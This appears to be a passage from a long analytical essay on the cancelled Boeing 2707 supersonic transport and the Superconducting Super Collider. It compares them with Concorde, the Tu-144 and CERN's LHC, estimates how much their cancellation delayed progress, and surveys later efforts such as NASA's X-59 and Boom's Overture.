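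On 3 June 1973 a Tu-144 broke up in the air at the Paris Air Show, killing its crew of six and eight people on the ground. (Goebel dates the crash to 9 June, but Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs* gives the correct date.) The French and Soviet governments investigated for a year and announced that they could not determine the cause. One theory is that the pilot dived to avoid a French fighter that was observing him and overstressed the aircraft as he pulled out. Another is that he was trying to outdo Concorde's display, but there is no good evidence for either theory.

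The Soviet airline Aeroflot began carrying passengers on the Tu-144 between Moscow and Alma-Ata, in Kazakhstan, on 1 November 1977, after a period of carrying mail and cargo. The cabin was cramped and extremely noisy. On 23 May 1978 a Tu-144D caught fire on a test flight, and members of the crew died in the emergency landing. Aeroflot withdrew the Tu-144 from passenger service within days.

The Tu-144 carried passengers for seven months. Goebel counts 102 passenger flights, while other accounts give 102 as the total including mail and cargo, with passengers on only 55. Some accounts say passenger service continued until 1983, but these totals are too low for that. Even one return trip a week would have produced nearly 600 flights by the middle of that year. The Soviet authorities formally ended the programme in 1983, after building 17 aircraft, the last of them in 1981. In their first year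 of Concorde service, British Airways and Air France together made about 110 flights a month, more than the Tu-144 ever made with passengers.

The Tu-144 passes the existence test because it carried fare-paying passengers faster than sound, but it fell much further short of the purpose than Concorde did. Aeroflot gave the aircraft up even though it had no competitor on the route and no shareholders to satisfy.

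### How they compared with Boeing's design

The table compares both aircraft with the 2707-300, the fixed-wing version that Boeing was developing when Congress ended its funding. Ranges are in statute miles. The American figures are all planned values, which favors the 2707-300 considerably, since Concorde and the Tu-144 had also looked better before they flew.

| | Concorde | Tu-144 | Boeing 2707-300 |
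|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising speed | 1,350 mph (Mach 2.05) | 1,450 mph (Mach 2.2), as designed | just under 1,800 mph (Mach 2.7) |
| Seats | about 100 | 140, as designed | 234 to 298 |
| Range | about 4,100 miles | 4,000 miles as designed, about 2,000 with the first engines | about 4,100 miles |
| Main material | aluminium | aluminium | titanium |
| First passenger service | 21 January 1976 | 1 November 1977 | planned for 1978 |

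Sources differ on how many seats the American aircraft, the Boeing 2707, would have had. Airways' *Boeing's Supersonic Dreams* gives 234 for the redesigned version, McLean gives 280, and Magruder (1970), in *The SST and the Good Earth*, promised between 260 and 298. Neither Concorde nor the Tu-144 came close to even the lowest of these figures. The 2707 was also designed to fly faster, though its range was about the same as Concorde's.

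One way to combine the two is to multiply the number of seats by the speed, which gives the seat-miles an aircraft can produce in an hour:

Concorde: 100 × 1,350 = 135,000

2707-300: 234 × 1,800 = 421,200

Concorde could provide roughly a third as many seat-miles an hour as the American 2707, or a quarter if the 2707 had 298 seats. It also provided fewer than the subsonic 747 it competed with, even though it flew more than twice as fast. A 747 with about 360 seats, flying at 580 miles an hour, provided some 209,000 seat-miles an hour. The 2707 would have provided about twice as many as the 747, and this was the centre of the official case for it. Magruder told Congress that by 1985 some 423 American SSTs could carry traffic that would otherwise require 720 additional 747s or 1,200 Concordes.

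However, supersonic aircraft fly below their cruising speed while climbing and descending, and below the speed of sound near land. McLean's totals for Concorde's first three years give an average of about 830 miles an hour, some 60 per cent of its cruising speed. The journey times that Magruder quoted in July 1970 lower the American figures in a similar way. He put the trip from New York to Rome at 4.8 hours by SST and 8.2 by subsonic jet, and Los Angeles to Tokyo at 5.5 hours against ten or more. On those trips the SST would have been about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast as a subsonic jet and, with two thirds of the 747's seats, would have done the work of 1.1 or 1.2 747s. Both trips were longer than the 2707's planned range, and it would have compared better on a nonstop crossing such as New York to Paris. But the promise that each SST would do the work of two 747s assumed a speed that it would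 have reached for only part of the flight.

### Would the larger aircraft have paid?

Concorde arguably failed because it was too small. Two pilots, a flight engineer and a set of complicated engines cost much the same whether they serve 100 passengers or 250. Magruder claimed that the 2707 would be 21 to 27 per cent more economical for airlines than Concorde and could break even with a smaller share of its seats filled. McLean also blames Concorde's difficulties partly on its small load and cautious design.

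The weights give this some support. Weight per seat is only a rough guide to running costs, but it affects both the price of an aircraft and the fuel it needs. At take-off, Concorde weighed about 4,100 pounds per seat and an early 747 about 2,000. The production 2707, at 750,000 pounds, would have weighed about 3,200 pounds per seat with 234 seats and 2,700 with 280. Boeing's design would therefore have closed roughly half the gap between Concorde and the subsonic jets.

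Airlines would have had to recover the rest from their passengers. Magruder said in 1970 that the SST could fly the long ocean routes profitably without a surcharge. McLean reports that tickets would have had to cost about 50 per cent more than the subsonic tourist fare for an airline to earn the same return. His figure deserves more weight because he was a NASA supersonic researcher who regretted the cancellation and had no reason to make the aircraft look worse. Some people would have paid that surcharge to save several hours, but Concorde was flying half empty with 100 seats, and the 2707 would have needed more than twice as many passengers for every departure.

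The official forecasts can also be checked, because Magruder made one for Concorde. In March 1971 he told the House subcommittee that with fares 15 per cent above economy, Concorde would earn airlines an after-tax return of 12.8 per cent if 55 per cent of its seats were filled, and over 20 per cent if 70 per cent were filled. Concorde did fill about 70 per cent of its seats on the North Atlantic, but British Airways and Air France lost money on it in nearly every one of the first five years. Much of the error came from the oil shock of 1973, which Magruder could not have foreseen. The 2707 would have faced the same fuel prices, however, and would have suffered more from them because it was heavier per seat than a 747.

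Noise might have kept the 2707 from its main job, crossing the North Atlantic. The only remedy available in 1971 for the roar at take-off was to fit oversized engines and run them below full power. By McLean's account, the extra weight and drag would have left the aircraft unable to make the crossing. Magruder was relying on better silencers that were still in testing. Boeing might have solved the problem in time. If it had not, airports might have refused the aircraft unless Boeing fitted the oversized engines and gave up the Atlantic route.

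Goebel concludes that the 2707 would never have paid for itself and that Congress was right to stop it, though for the wrong reasons. *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* is slightly more favourable, concluding that the technology of the time would have produced "at best" a marginal aircraft, both economically and environmentally. Two studies for the Federal Aviation Agency, by the RAND Corporation in 1962 and the Stanford Research Institute in 1963, had already found no direct economic justification for the programme. McLean, who believed that a good supersonic airliner was possible, accepts that engineers in the 1960s did not know enough to build an economical one. The argument that its size would have made the 2707 viable rests mainly on forecasts by the office promoting it. Its size would probably have made it a better business than Concorde, which was a poor one.

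### When it might have entered service

The official date for the American SST to enter service kept slipping, and after nearly eight years of work it was no closer than when Kennedy announced the program. In 1963 the Federal Aviation Agency planned to have the aircraft in service by the summer of 1970, seven years away. In a 1967 news report, republished as *U.S. Seeks to Enter the Supersonic Transport Business* (2017), Boeing officials spoke of 1974, again seven years away. In July 1970 Magruder gave the date as 1978, and in February 1971 he told an audience in New York that commercial use was still eight years off.

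The foreign aircraft are a better guide than these plans to when Boeing's aircraft would have entered service. Concorde took six years and ten months from its first flight to its first paying passengers, and the Tu-144 took eight years and ten months. Boeing expected to fly its prototype in March 1973. Adding Concorde's interval gives the beginning of 1980, and the Tu-144's gives the beginning of 1982. Boeing had more experience with airliners than Tupolev, and it had put the 747 into service less than a year after its first flight. But it would have been introducing both a new structural material and a much higher speed, and the prototype could easily have been late. A fair estimate is that passenger service would have begun between 1978 and 1982 if somebody had paid for production, which Boeing had said it would not do.

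Concorde carried its first passengers in January 1976, four years and ten months after the Senate's vote in March 1971. That was two to six years before Boeing would have been ready to carry passengers, so the vote did not delay the world's first supersonic passenger service.

For an airliner as large and fast as the 2707, the lag has passed 55 years and is still growing. How much of that counts as delay depends on what would have happened after the prototypes flew. If governments had paid for production and the aircraft had entered service between 1978 and 1982, the delay so far is 44 to 48 years. If the prototypes had confirmed Boeing's doubts about the economics, no airliner would have followed, and Congress delayed only the test flights.

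## How long did CERN take to do the Super Collider's work?

When Congress stopped the Superconducting Super Collider in October 1993, the LHC was only a design and some test magnets, and another collider was running in the tunnel it would need. Concorde and the Tu-144, by contrast, were already flying when Congress stopped the American SST. CERN had been planning the LHC for about as long as the Americans had been planning the SSC, but because the LHC was still unbuilt in 1993, some accounts treat it as a response to the cancellation. The Dallas Observer's *How Texas Came Within an Atom's Breadth of Discovering the God Particle*, for example, describes it as a machine designed to fill the vacuum that the SSC left.

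CERN dug the tunnel in the 1980s for the Large Electron-Positron collider (LEP), which collided electrons with their antiparticles. Electrons are so light that they radiate away much of their energy when magnets bend their path, so LEP needed the gentle curve of a 27-kilometre ring to reach about 0.2 TeV. Protons are about 1,800 times heavier and lose very little energy this way, so they could reach far higher energies in the same tunnel if the magnets were strong enough to hold them on course. *FCC-ee* (2019), a paper about a proposed later collider, says that physicists realised this soon after they began discussing LEP in 1976, and that the LHC would probably never have happened without the LEP tunnel.

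In March 1984 CERN and a committee of European physicists held a workshop on building a hadron collider in the LEP tunnel, which CERN's *A Large Hadron Collider in the LEP Tunnel?* calls the first official recognition of the LHC concept. CERN Courier's *Early days* (2008) reprints a report from that June saying that CERN had kept a proton machine in mind when it chose the tunnel's size. The workshop concluded that the new machine needed at least 10 TeV, so that the quarks and gluons inside the protons would typically collide with at least 1 TeV. It produced no cost estimate. LEP had priority, and Herwig Schopper, CERN's director-general, did not expect the proton collider before the mid-1990s.

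American plans did affect the timing. The workshop took place less than a year after the American panel recommended a giant collider. Chris Llewellyn Smith, who gave a summary talk there and later ran CERN, agreed in an interview with the historian Michael Riordan that the American proposal hurried the Europeans (Riordan (2010), in *Christopher Llewellyn Smith*). He also recalled a feeling in Europe that the Americans had chosen their collider's energy because no machine in the LEP tunnel could reach it, though he did not know whether this was true.

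The suspicion is more plausible for 1990 than for 1983. In 1983, the American panel recommended 20 to 40 TeV, and the bottom of that range was close to what CERN then thought it could achieve. But in 1990 another panel insisted on 40 TeV, even though a cut to 35 would have saved hundreds of millions of dollars. Riordan (2016) thinks politics played a part, because a smaller SSC would have given Congress reason to ask why American physicists did not simply join the LHC.

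By then the European project had a detailed design. *The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in the LEP Tunnel* (Brianti, 1988) described a 16 TeV machine and reported that a short model magnet had passed its tests that April. About 500 physicists met in Aachen in October 1990 to make the scientific case for the LHC. In December 1991, 22 months before Congress cancelled the SSC, the 16 countries then on CERN's Council agreed unanimously that the LHC was the "right machine" for the laboratory's future, and the Council's president announced that "the LHC project now exists", according to another report in CERN Courier's *Early days* (2008). But the vote did not commit anyone to pay for construction. In May 1993 the General Accounting Office named the LHC as the SSC's closest competitor but pointed out that CERN had not yet approved it, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *New GAO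 Report Examines SSC Cost and Benefits* (1993).

### Why the tunnel limited the energy

The rule of thumb for bending protons can be written in smaller units, with momentum in GeV/c:

momentum (GeV/c) ≈ 0.3 × magnetic field (tesla) × bending radius (metres).

A GeV is a thousandth of a TeV, and *c* is the speed of light. Protons in these machines travel so close to that speed that their momentum in GeV/c is practically the same number as their energy in GeV. For the two colliders, the rule gives:

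LHC: 0.3 × 8.33 × 2,804 ≈ 7,007 GeV/c, or 7 TeV per beam

SSC: 0.3 × 6.6 × 10,100 ≈ 19,998 GeV/c, or 20 TeV per beam

*The Quest for Understanding* (2024), a proposal for an upgraded SSC, confirms the LHC's magnetic field of 8.3 tesla, and *Hadron Colliders, the Top Quark, and the Higgs Sector* confirms the SSC's 6.6 tesla. The bending radii are smaller than the radii of the tunnels. The LHC's tunnel is 26.7 kilometres around, which gives it a radius of about 4,250 metres, but the magnets bend the beam along only two thirds of the ring. Detectors, focusing magnets and accelerating equipment take up the rest. The LHC has 1,232 bending magnets, each with a field about 14.3 metres long, for a total of 17.6 kilometres. Dividing by 2π gives a bending radius of 2,804 metres. The SSC's bending radius of 10,100 metres implies 63.5 kilometres of bending in an 87-kilometre ring. That is 73 per cent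 of the ring, compared with 66 per cent at the LHC, which is plausible because straight sections take up a smaller share of a larger ring.

To match the SSC's 20 TeV per beam in the LEP tunnel, CERN would have needed magnets of nearly 24 tesla, almost three times as strong as the ones it built. With magnets of the SSC's strength, the LHC would have reached only about 11 TeV in total. CERN's designers first aimed for 10 tesla and 8 TeV per beam, then lowered both targets. They got above 8 tesla by cooling niobium-titanium coils to −271 °C with superfluid helium. Burton Richter, a former director of the Stanford accelerator laboratory, notes in *High Energy Colliding Beams; What Is Their Future?* (2014) that the LHC's magnets ran at a field about 30 per cent higher than the SSC's design. The SSC's bending radius was 3.6 times the LHC's, but the LHC's stronger magnets reduced the SSC's energy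 advantage to 2.9 times.

### More collisions instead of more energy

CERN tried to make up for the remaining energy gap with higher luminosity, which produces more collisions. In *The LHC Timeline* (2017), Luciano Maiani, a former director-general, recalls that his predecessor Carlo Rubbia set up a working group to study how far this could work. The group's argument kept most European physicists behind the LHC while the Americans were building a more powerful machine. The argument was good for light particles but weaker for heavy ones.

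If the two colliding quarks or gluons carry equal shares of their protons' energy, each share must be at least the new particle's mass divided by the collider's total energy. For a 0.125 TeV Higgs boson at a 14 TeV collider, that is 0.125 ÷ 14, or about 0.9 per cent.

| Particle | Share needed at 14 TeV | Share needed at 40 TeV |
|---|---|---|
| Higgs boson, 0.125 TeV | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Hypothetical particle, 2.5 TeV | 18% | 6% |
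| Hypothetical particle, 5 TeV | 36% | 12.5% |

A proton contains many gluons with less than one per cent of its energy, so both machines would have had plenty of collisions capable of making a Higgs. John Gunion, a physicist at the University of California, Davis, told Scientific American for *The Supercollider That Never Was* that with a tenth of the LHC's luminosity, the SSC would have produced about half as many Higgs bosons. The SSC's higher energy would therefore have made a Higgs about five times as likely at a given luminosity, but the LHC's tenfold advantage in luminosity more than makes up for that.

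To make a 5 TeV particle, the LHC needs a quark or gluon from each proton carrying a third of that proton's energy, and very few do. The SSC would need only an eighth, which is far more common. The advantage of higher energy therefore grows steeply with the particle's mass. *Physics at a 100 TeV pp collider* (2016) gives figures for a larger jump, from 14 to 100 TeV. The supply of suitable collisions rises at most tenfold for masses below about 0.1 TeV. For pairs of gluons, it rises about a hundredfold at 1 TeV and a hundred thousandfold near 7 TeV, though for pairs of quarks the increase near 7 TeV is only about two hundredfold. Ten times the luminosity could cancel the advantage at the lowest masses but not at the highest.

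Higher luminosity extends a collider's reach a little. *Luminosity goals for a 100-TeV pp collider* (2015) calculates that ten times as much data would let the LHC find one kind of hypothetical heavy particle at masses about 20 per cent higher. For a similar particle, *High Energy Hadron Colliders* (2013) finds that ten times the luminosity at 14 TeV helps more than the higher energy the paper considers at masses below about 2.5 TeV, and less above that.

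Rubbia's group came to a similar conclusion. According to Maiani, it found that the SSC could discover particles up to about 5 TeV, and that an LHC with a hundred times the usual luminosity could reach 2.5 to 3 TeV, only a little over half as far. The comparison may have understated the SSC's advantage, because Maiani gives its luminosity as about 10³² per square centimetre per second, a tenth of the usual design figure. He also concedes that the Americans could have raised their luminosity later, while CERN could not easily have raised its energy.

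CERN had a fair point about the SSC's luminosity, though. Brianti and Potter (1992) explained that the likelihood of collisions between quarks falls as the square of the energy, so a more powerful machine needs more luminosity to be equally productive. By that rule the SSC should have had about eight times the LHC's luminosity, but its designers planned for a tenth of the LHC's. Physicists could still have found a fairly light Higgs, but would have had few events at the highest energies until they improved the machine.

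High luminosity also made the detectors harder to build. At Aachen, physicists expected the LHC's bunches of protons to cross every 15 billionths of a second and produce billions of particles a second, which the detectors would have to sort and survive. CERN gambled that it could build such detectors, and it did. Physicists needed so many collisions because the clearest signs of a Higgs are rare. Only about one Higgs in 8,000 decays into four electrons or muons, one of the two patterns that mattered most in the discovery.

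*Directions in High Energy Physics* (1996) even called the cancellation "not so bad" because the Super Collider and CERN's Large Hadron Collider had similar potential. That was reasonable for the search for a light Higgs, but not for particles with masses of several TeV.

### One machine, two approvals

CERN's Council approved construction of the LHC on 16 December 1994, 14 months after Congress cancelled the SSC. The Council's members wanted to build it without increasing CERN's budget, so CERN (1994) announced a two-stage plan. A 10 TeV collider would start in 2004, and CERN would add magnets to reach 14 TeV by 2008. If countries outside CERN contributed enough money, the Council could return to building the whole machine in one stage.

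Two physicists, Friedrich Dydak and Peter Jenni, told colleagues in a message that day that the first stage would have only two thirds of the magnets, and that the full machine could be ready in 2004 with the expected outside contributions. Hrivnac (1994) forwarded the message to an internet newsgroup in *LHC has been approved today*. The missing magnets explain the lower energy, by the bending rule. With a third of them gone, the beam bends only two thirds as much at a given energy, so the protons must have about two thirds of the full energy to stay in the tunnel. Two thirds of 14 TeV is 9.3 TeV, close to the announced 10.

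In 1994 the CERN Council committed itself to a 14 TeV machine. By the end of 1996 several non-member countries, including the United States, had promised enough help for the Council to drop its two-stage plan and decide to build the machine in one step. Sources therefore disagree about when CERN approved the LHC. CERN's *Switching on the Large Hadron Collider* describes both decisions, while Riordan and AIP's *The Life of the LHC and the Death of the SSC* give 1996. The 1994 date is better for judging how quickly CERN acted after the cancellation, because the Council had by then agreed to build the LHC with or without outside money.

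### From approval to the Higgs boson

Construction of the LHC began in 1997. The 1988 design had placed its magnets above LEP's so that both machines could share the tunnel, but CERN abandoned that plan. It ran LEP until November 2000 and then had to remove it before installing the LHC. CERN also paid for the work out of a nearly fixed budget, and the cost of the machine rose from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009. When the project had a large overrun in 2001, the CERN Council dealt with it internally. Riordan contrasts this with the SSC's yearly threats of termination, and credits Lyndon Evans, who managed the LHC throughout its construction.

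CERN's LHC was delayed but not cancelled. At the beginning of 1994, CERN planned to start it in 2002, according to Schopper in *All Eyes on Europe*. By 2000, *Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale* gave 2005 as the planned completion date. The first beam went round the ring on 10 September 2008.

Nine days later, during tests without beam, an electrical connection between two magnets failed. Dozens of magnets lost their superconductivity, liquid helium escaped and expanded violently, and the pressure pushed some magnets off their supports. Repairs took more than a year. The magnets need more current to steer higher-energy beams, and engineers worried that other connections might fail at full current, so they limited the machine to about half its design energy.

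The LHC took the energy record on 30 November 2009, when its beams reached 1.18 TeV each. It produced its first collisions at 7 TeV on 30 March 2010, and CERN raised the energy to 8 TeV in 2012. On 4 July 2012 the teams running its two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS, announced that they had found a new particle with a mass of about 0.125 TeV. Further measurements confirmed that it was a Higgs boson. After a long shutdown to strengthen the connections between its magnets, the LHC began taking data at 13 TeV in June 2015. It began taking data at 13.6 TeV in July 2022.

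The LHC was built, but it does not meet the SSC's specification. Its highest energy is about a third of what was planned for the SSC, although it has run at about twenty times the SSC's planned luminosity. It has only partly fulfilled the SSC's purpose, because it found the Higgs boson but could not search the SSC's full energy range.

CERN had some luck in finding the Higgs. Nobody knew its mass in the 1980s, and the SSC's designers wanted to be able to find whatever gives particles their mass even if that required collisions between quarks and gluons at 2 TeV. Riordan says the LHC was better sized for the discovery, "somewhat fortuitously", because the Higgs was so light. He argues that a 20 TeV American collider, or even the 4 to 5 TeV one that Fermilab proposed in 1983, would have found it too. He is probably right, but he makes that argument knowing the mass. If the Higgs had been much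 heavier, the SSC's extra energy could have been decisive.

### When the Super Collider might have run

The SSC's expected completion date moved back almost as fast as time passed. Rezendes (1993) gave Congress the successive dates on behalf of the General Accounting Office in *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*. In 1987, the Department of Energy expected to finish in 1996, nine years away. In January 1991, it expected to finish in 1999, more than eight years away. In April 1993, President Clinton's plan to spread out the spending added another three years, and the department then told the laboratory to assume completion at the end of 2002, nearly ten years away.

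Even that date depended on a large increase in funding later. Clinton's plan provided $551 million for 1995, rising to $591 million in 1997 and then to $812 million in 1998. The laboratory had calculated that it could never finish if federal money stayed at $550 million a year, because overheads and inflation would eventually absorb most of the budget. A department official replied that managers could reorganise the work to suit a smaller budget, up to a point. Rezendes warned that if funding stayed at the level planned for 1995 to 1997, the project "may never be completed".

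The project also faced technical risks. A review in summer 1993 found that the work was about 20 per cent complete and likely to slip by about a year even without Clinton's change, according to AIP's *DOE Committee Reviews SSC Cost and Schedule* (1993). The laboratory had not yet started mass-producing the magnets or built the last of the smaller accelerators that would feed the main ring.

The beginning of 2003 is therefore about the earliest reasonable date for the SSC's first high-energy collisions. The LHC's first high-energy collisions came about five years after the completion date that CERN was still planning for in 2000, and a similar delay would have moved the SSC's to the beginning of 2008. Both dates depend on Congress continuing to fund the SSC, which was doubtful in 1993.

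Published estimates of when the SSC would have found the Higgs are mostly more optimistic. Schwitters's estimate of a ten-year gain also appears in The Texas Tribune (2012), and the Dallas Observer feature put the gain at 10 or even 15 years. A gain of 15 years over CERN's announcement would put the discovery in July 1997, two years before the SSC's completion date in the 1991 schedule. A ten-year gain would put it in July 2002, which fits the 1991 schedule but is six months before the completion date in the final schedule. Scientific American more cautiously suggested that Peter Higgs might have received his Nobel Prize "a few years earlier".

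A better estimate adds the time needed to collect and analyse data. The LHC took 27 months from its first 7 TeV collisions to the announcement of the Higgs discovery. The SSC would have had much more energy, which might have made the search quicker. *Charting the Course for Elementary Particle Physics*, a review from shortly before the LHC started, projected that a few per cent of the LHC's design luminosity would be enough to see a light Higgs in the first experimental year. The SSC's planned luminosity was above that level. But new colliders rarely reach their planned luminosity at the start, and the SSC's laboratory had never run a collider. If the SSC had also taken 27 months, the discovery would have come between the spring of 2005 and the spring of 2010.

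### The lag and the delay

The lags in this table start from the House's final vote in October 1993. The delays compare what happened with a hypothetical SSC that began colliding protons between 2003 and 2008.

| Achievement | Date | Lag | Delay, if the SSC had been finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record above the Tevatron's | 30 November 2009 | 16 years 1 month | about 2 to 7 years |
| First collisions at 7 TeV | 30 March 2010 | 16 years 5 months | about 2 to 7 years |
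| Higgs boson announced | 4 July 2012 | 18 years 8 months | about 2 to 7 years |
| Collisions at 40 TeV | not reached by December 2026 | 33 years and growing | about 19 to 24 years and growing |

The first three delays are much shorter than the lags because the SSC still needed at least nine years of work when Congress stopped it. If Congress had spared it in 1993 and cancelled it in 1995, the delay would have been zero, and the United States would have spent more money for the same result. The range in the table therefore applies only if the SSC would otherwise have been completed, which the record does not establish. If it had been, physicists probably would have found the Higgs boson a few years sooner.

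The delay is longer for energies above the LHC's, and the harm to physics is harder to judge. The LHC has found no elementary particle beyond the Higgs. The SSC might or might not have found something between roughly 3 and 5 TeV.

### Sixteen years at the same energy

The energy record stayed in the United States after Congress cancelled the Super Collider. Fermilab's Tevatron, which collided protons with antiprotons, held it until the LHC's beams broke it in November 2009. The Tevatron had reached 1.8 TeV in 1986, and an upgrade raised this to 1.96 TeV in 2001, so the record rose by only about 9 per cent in the 16 years after the cancellation.

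Earlier progress had been much faster. CERN's first proton collider opened around 1970 and eventually reached 0.063 TeV. The Tevatron's 1.8 TeV, roughly 16 years after that opening, was nearly 29 times as high. *Prospects for Colliders* estimates that the useful energy of proton colliders had been growing tenfold every 13 years, which would give a 17-fold increase in 16 years. It also says that the SSC's cancellation had hampered progress.

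Physicists still learned a great deal during the pause. In 1995 the Tevatron discovered the top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle (*How hadron collider experiments contributed to the development of QCD*, 2018). In July 2012 Fermilab also reported a three-sigma sign of the Higgs in data from the Tevatron, which had closed the year before (Physics World). Random fluctuations produce a signal that strong about once in 700 tries. Physicists normally claim a discovery only at five sigma, or about one in 3.5 million. Low energy severely handicapped the Tevatron. The physicist Chris Quigg calculated in *LHC Physics Potential vs. Energy* (2009) that for one Higgs signal the LHC at 7 TeV could match the Tevatron's sensitivity with a thirtieth of the data.

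The cancellation caused only part of the 16-year pause. On the range of dates above, the SSC would have broken the Tevatron's record 9 to 14 years after October 1993, so the record would have stood for most of that time anyway. The larger loss came afterwards, because an SSC working as designed would have multiplied the record by about 20, while the LHC has so far multiplied it by seven.

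## Has anyone since built what Congress cancelled?

Nobody has. As of December 2026, no supersonic airliner is in service, 23 years after Concorde last carried passengers, and no collider has exceeded the LHC's 13.6 TeV. Designers have since produced many plans, a few of which would have matched or beaten the American originals.

### Research that led to no airliner

NASA began its Supersonic Cruise Research programme in 1971, the year of the Senate vote. In 1976 it added a second, on variable-cycle engines, which change how much air flows round the core during flight so that one engine can suit both take-off and Mach 2. McLean thought the two programmes had brought a clean and competitive supersonic airliner "very near at hand".

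Both ended in 1981. The Reagan administration, which took office that January, was trimming NASA's aeronautics budget because it believed companies should pay for commercially valuable research. No company was planning an aircraft that needed this research. McLean wrote that after 1981 the United States had no focused work left on the technology, and he saw little prospect of a large American supersonic aircraft.

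NASA tried again in 1990 with the High-Speed Research programme, which it ran with Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and the two big American engine makers. They wanted an airliner that could carry about 300 passengers some 5,700 miles at Mach 2.4, with fares no more than 20 per cent above ordinary ones. At about 1,580 miles an hour, it would have provided some 475,000 seat-miles an hour, compared with 421,000 to 536,000 for the cancelled Boeing 2707, depending on the number of seats. The new design was a little slower than the 2707 but could fly much further, and it is the nearest anyone has come to a replacement.

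The researchers made progress on the ozone problem by designing combustors that produced far less nitrogen oxide. They also paid Tupolev to fly a Tu-144 again as a flying laboratory, and it made 27 flights between 1996 and 1999. They made less progress on the sonic boom, and assumed that the aircraft would fly below the speed of sound over land. Airport noise standards were changing, and the new limit was stricter than any the 2707 had faced. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had announced in 1994 that a future supersonic airliner could be no noisier around airports than a newly certified subsonic one, a policy recounted in the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026).

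At the end of 1998 Boeing, which had by then absorbed McDonnell Douglas, reduced its role in the work and put off any such airliner until at least about 2020. NASA closed the programme in 1999, after spending more than $1 billion. Boeing's reasons were much like those it had given thirty years before. It would have needed many billions more to develop an aircraft that might not sell. McLean's "very near at hand" was too hopeful, since nine more years of research did not persuade Boeing, the only company that could have built the aircraft, to go ahead.

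The Europeans spent less and also built no supersonic airliner. Aérospatiale and British Aerospace, the successors of the companies that had built Concorde, each studied a replacement in the 1980s, and in 1994 they merged their research with that of a German partner. Their design would have carried about 250 passengers at Mach 2, or roughly 330,000 seat-miles an hour, well over twice Concorde's figure, but no government or airline offered to pay for it. From 2005 to 2009 the European Union funded a study of a much smaller supersonic business jet, which did not reach production either.

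### Supersonic flight without the boom

NASA's present project, the X-59, is more modest. Built by Lockheed Martin, it carries one pilot and no passengers, and NASA wants to use it to find out how much noise people on the ground will tolerate. An ordinary supersonic aircraft makes many small shock waves from its nose, wings, engine inlets and other parts. On the way down these merge into two large ones, which people hear as a sonic boom. The X-59 is long and thin, with its engine on top, so that the small waves stay separate and arrive as a softer thump. AIAA's *NASA's X-59 Moves Closer to Boom-Free Supersonic Travel* (2026) quotes a comparison of the sound to a car door slamming 20 feet away.

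The X-59 first flew in October 2025. On 12 June 2026 it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, the conditions NASA has chosen for its flights over towns (NASA, 2026). By late October it had made 41 flights and reached Mach 1.53, according to *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 Supersonic Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026). NASA took the aircraft over from Lockheed Martin on 18 November. NASA will next measure the aircraft's sonic thump over California, and will later get the main result by flying it over communities and surveying the residents.

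Boom Supersonic, a company near Denver that wants to build an airliner, has taken a different approach. Its single-seat test aircraft, the XB-1, is about a third of the planned airliner's size and first exceeded Mach 1 in January 2025. On its second supersonic flight, on 10 February, it used a technique called Mach cutoff, which keeps the sonic boom from reaching the ground.

The technique works because sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground. As a shock wave slants down towards the ground, its lower part enters faster air and pulls ahead, which bends the wave's path back upwards. If the aircraft is not flying too fast, the wave turns round before it reaches the surface. Leaving winds aside, the aircraft must stay below the speed of sound at the ground, about 760 miles an hour. At 36,000 feet, where sound travels at about 660, its highest Mach number is therefore

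760 ÷ 660 ≈ 1.15.

Favourable winds can raise this speed somewhat, but not to anything close to Mach 2. Los Angeles to New York is about 2,475 miles. A subsonic jet at 580 miles an hour covers that in 4.3 hours. An aircraft at 760 miles an hour would take 3.3 hours, and one free to fly at Mach 1.7 would take 2.2 hours.

These flights matter because American law is changing. An executive order of June 2025 told the FAA to end the 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over land. In June 2026 the FAA proposed replacing the ban with a noise limit. Airlines could fly faster than sound over the United States if the boom raised the air pressure on the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom raised it by about 2 pounds. The limit would also cover secondary booms, which travel upwards and bend back down from the upper atmosphere, as some of Concorde's did over New England.

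The House passed a bill in March that would do the same, but the Senate has not yet voted on it. The FAA hopes to finish this rule and a second one by mid-2027 (Weitering, 2026, *FAA Proposes Noise Rule for Supersonic Flight Over Land*).

The proposal would do less for a fast airliner than "lifting the ban" implies. It would allow flight over land at Mach cutoff, but the FAA says it would not allow a low boom like the X-59's if the pressure exceeded the limit. A 2707 at Mach 2.7 would still be confined to the oceans. The FAA has left airport noise, the other complaint of 1970, to its second rule, and does not expect any manufacturer to apply for approval of an aircraft based on the first rule alone. An international standard for low booms is not due until 2031.

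### Overture and the Chinese design

Boom's Overture is the only supersonic airliner with a customer list. It would carry 60 to 80 passengers at about 1,800 kilometres an hour, or Mach 1.7, and cross from New York to London in about three and a half hours, according to InternetUA's *Надзвукові пасажирські польоти можуть повернутися* (2026). Unlike Concorde, it would have no afterburners. Boom counts 130 orders and pre-orders from three airlines. The American SST had slightly fewer reservations in 1969, 122, and they were poor evidence of sales.

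Boom has had to develop its own engine because none of the established makers would supply one. It first ran the core, the engine's hot central part, on 21 November 2026. The core started on the second attempt and ran briefly. *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (Kardoudi, 2026) describes Boom's other use for the core, in gas turbines that generate electricity for AI data centres. The turbines will go on sale before the airliner. They could help fund it or become Boom's main business, but it is too early to tell which.

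Boom has been promising passenger service in 2029. Scott Kirby, the chief executive of United Airlines, which was one of Boom's first customers, said in October 2026 that this was "not going to happen in '29" (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026). He is surely right, because no Overture has flown and Concorde needed almost seven years from its first flight to its first passengers. If an Overture first flew in 2029 and took as long as Concorde did, it would carry its first passengers in about 2036.

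Even a successful Overture would fall far short of the 2707. With 60 to 80 seats and a speed of 1,120 miles an hour, it would provide between 67,000 and 90,000 seat-miles an hour, a sixth to a fifth of what Boeing planned and less than Concorde provided. Boom chose the small cabin deliberately. Concorde flew half empty in its early years, and a smaller cabin that sells mostly business-class seats is easier to fill. Overture might well meet Kennedy's demand for commercial success better than any earlier supersonic airliner, but it would not break their records for size or speed.

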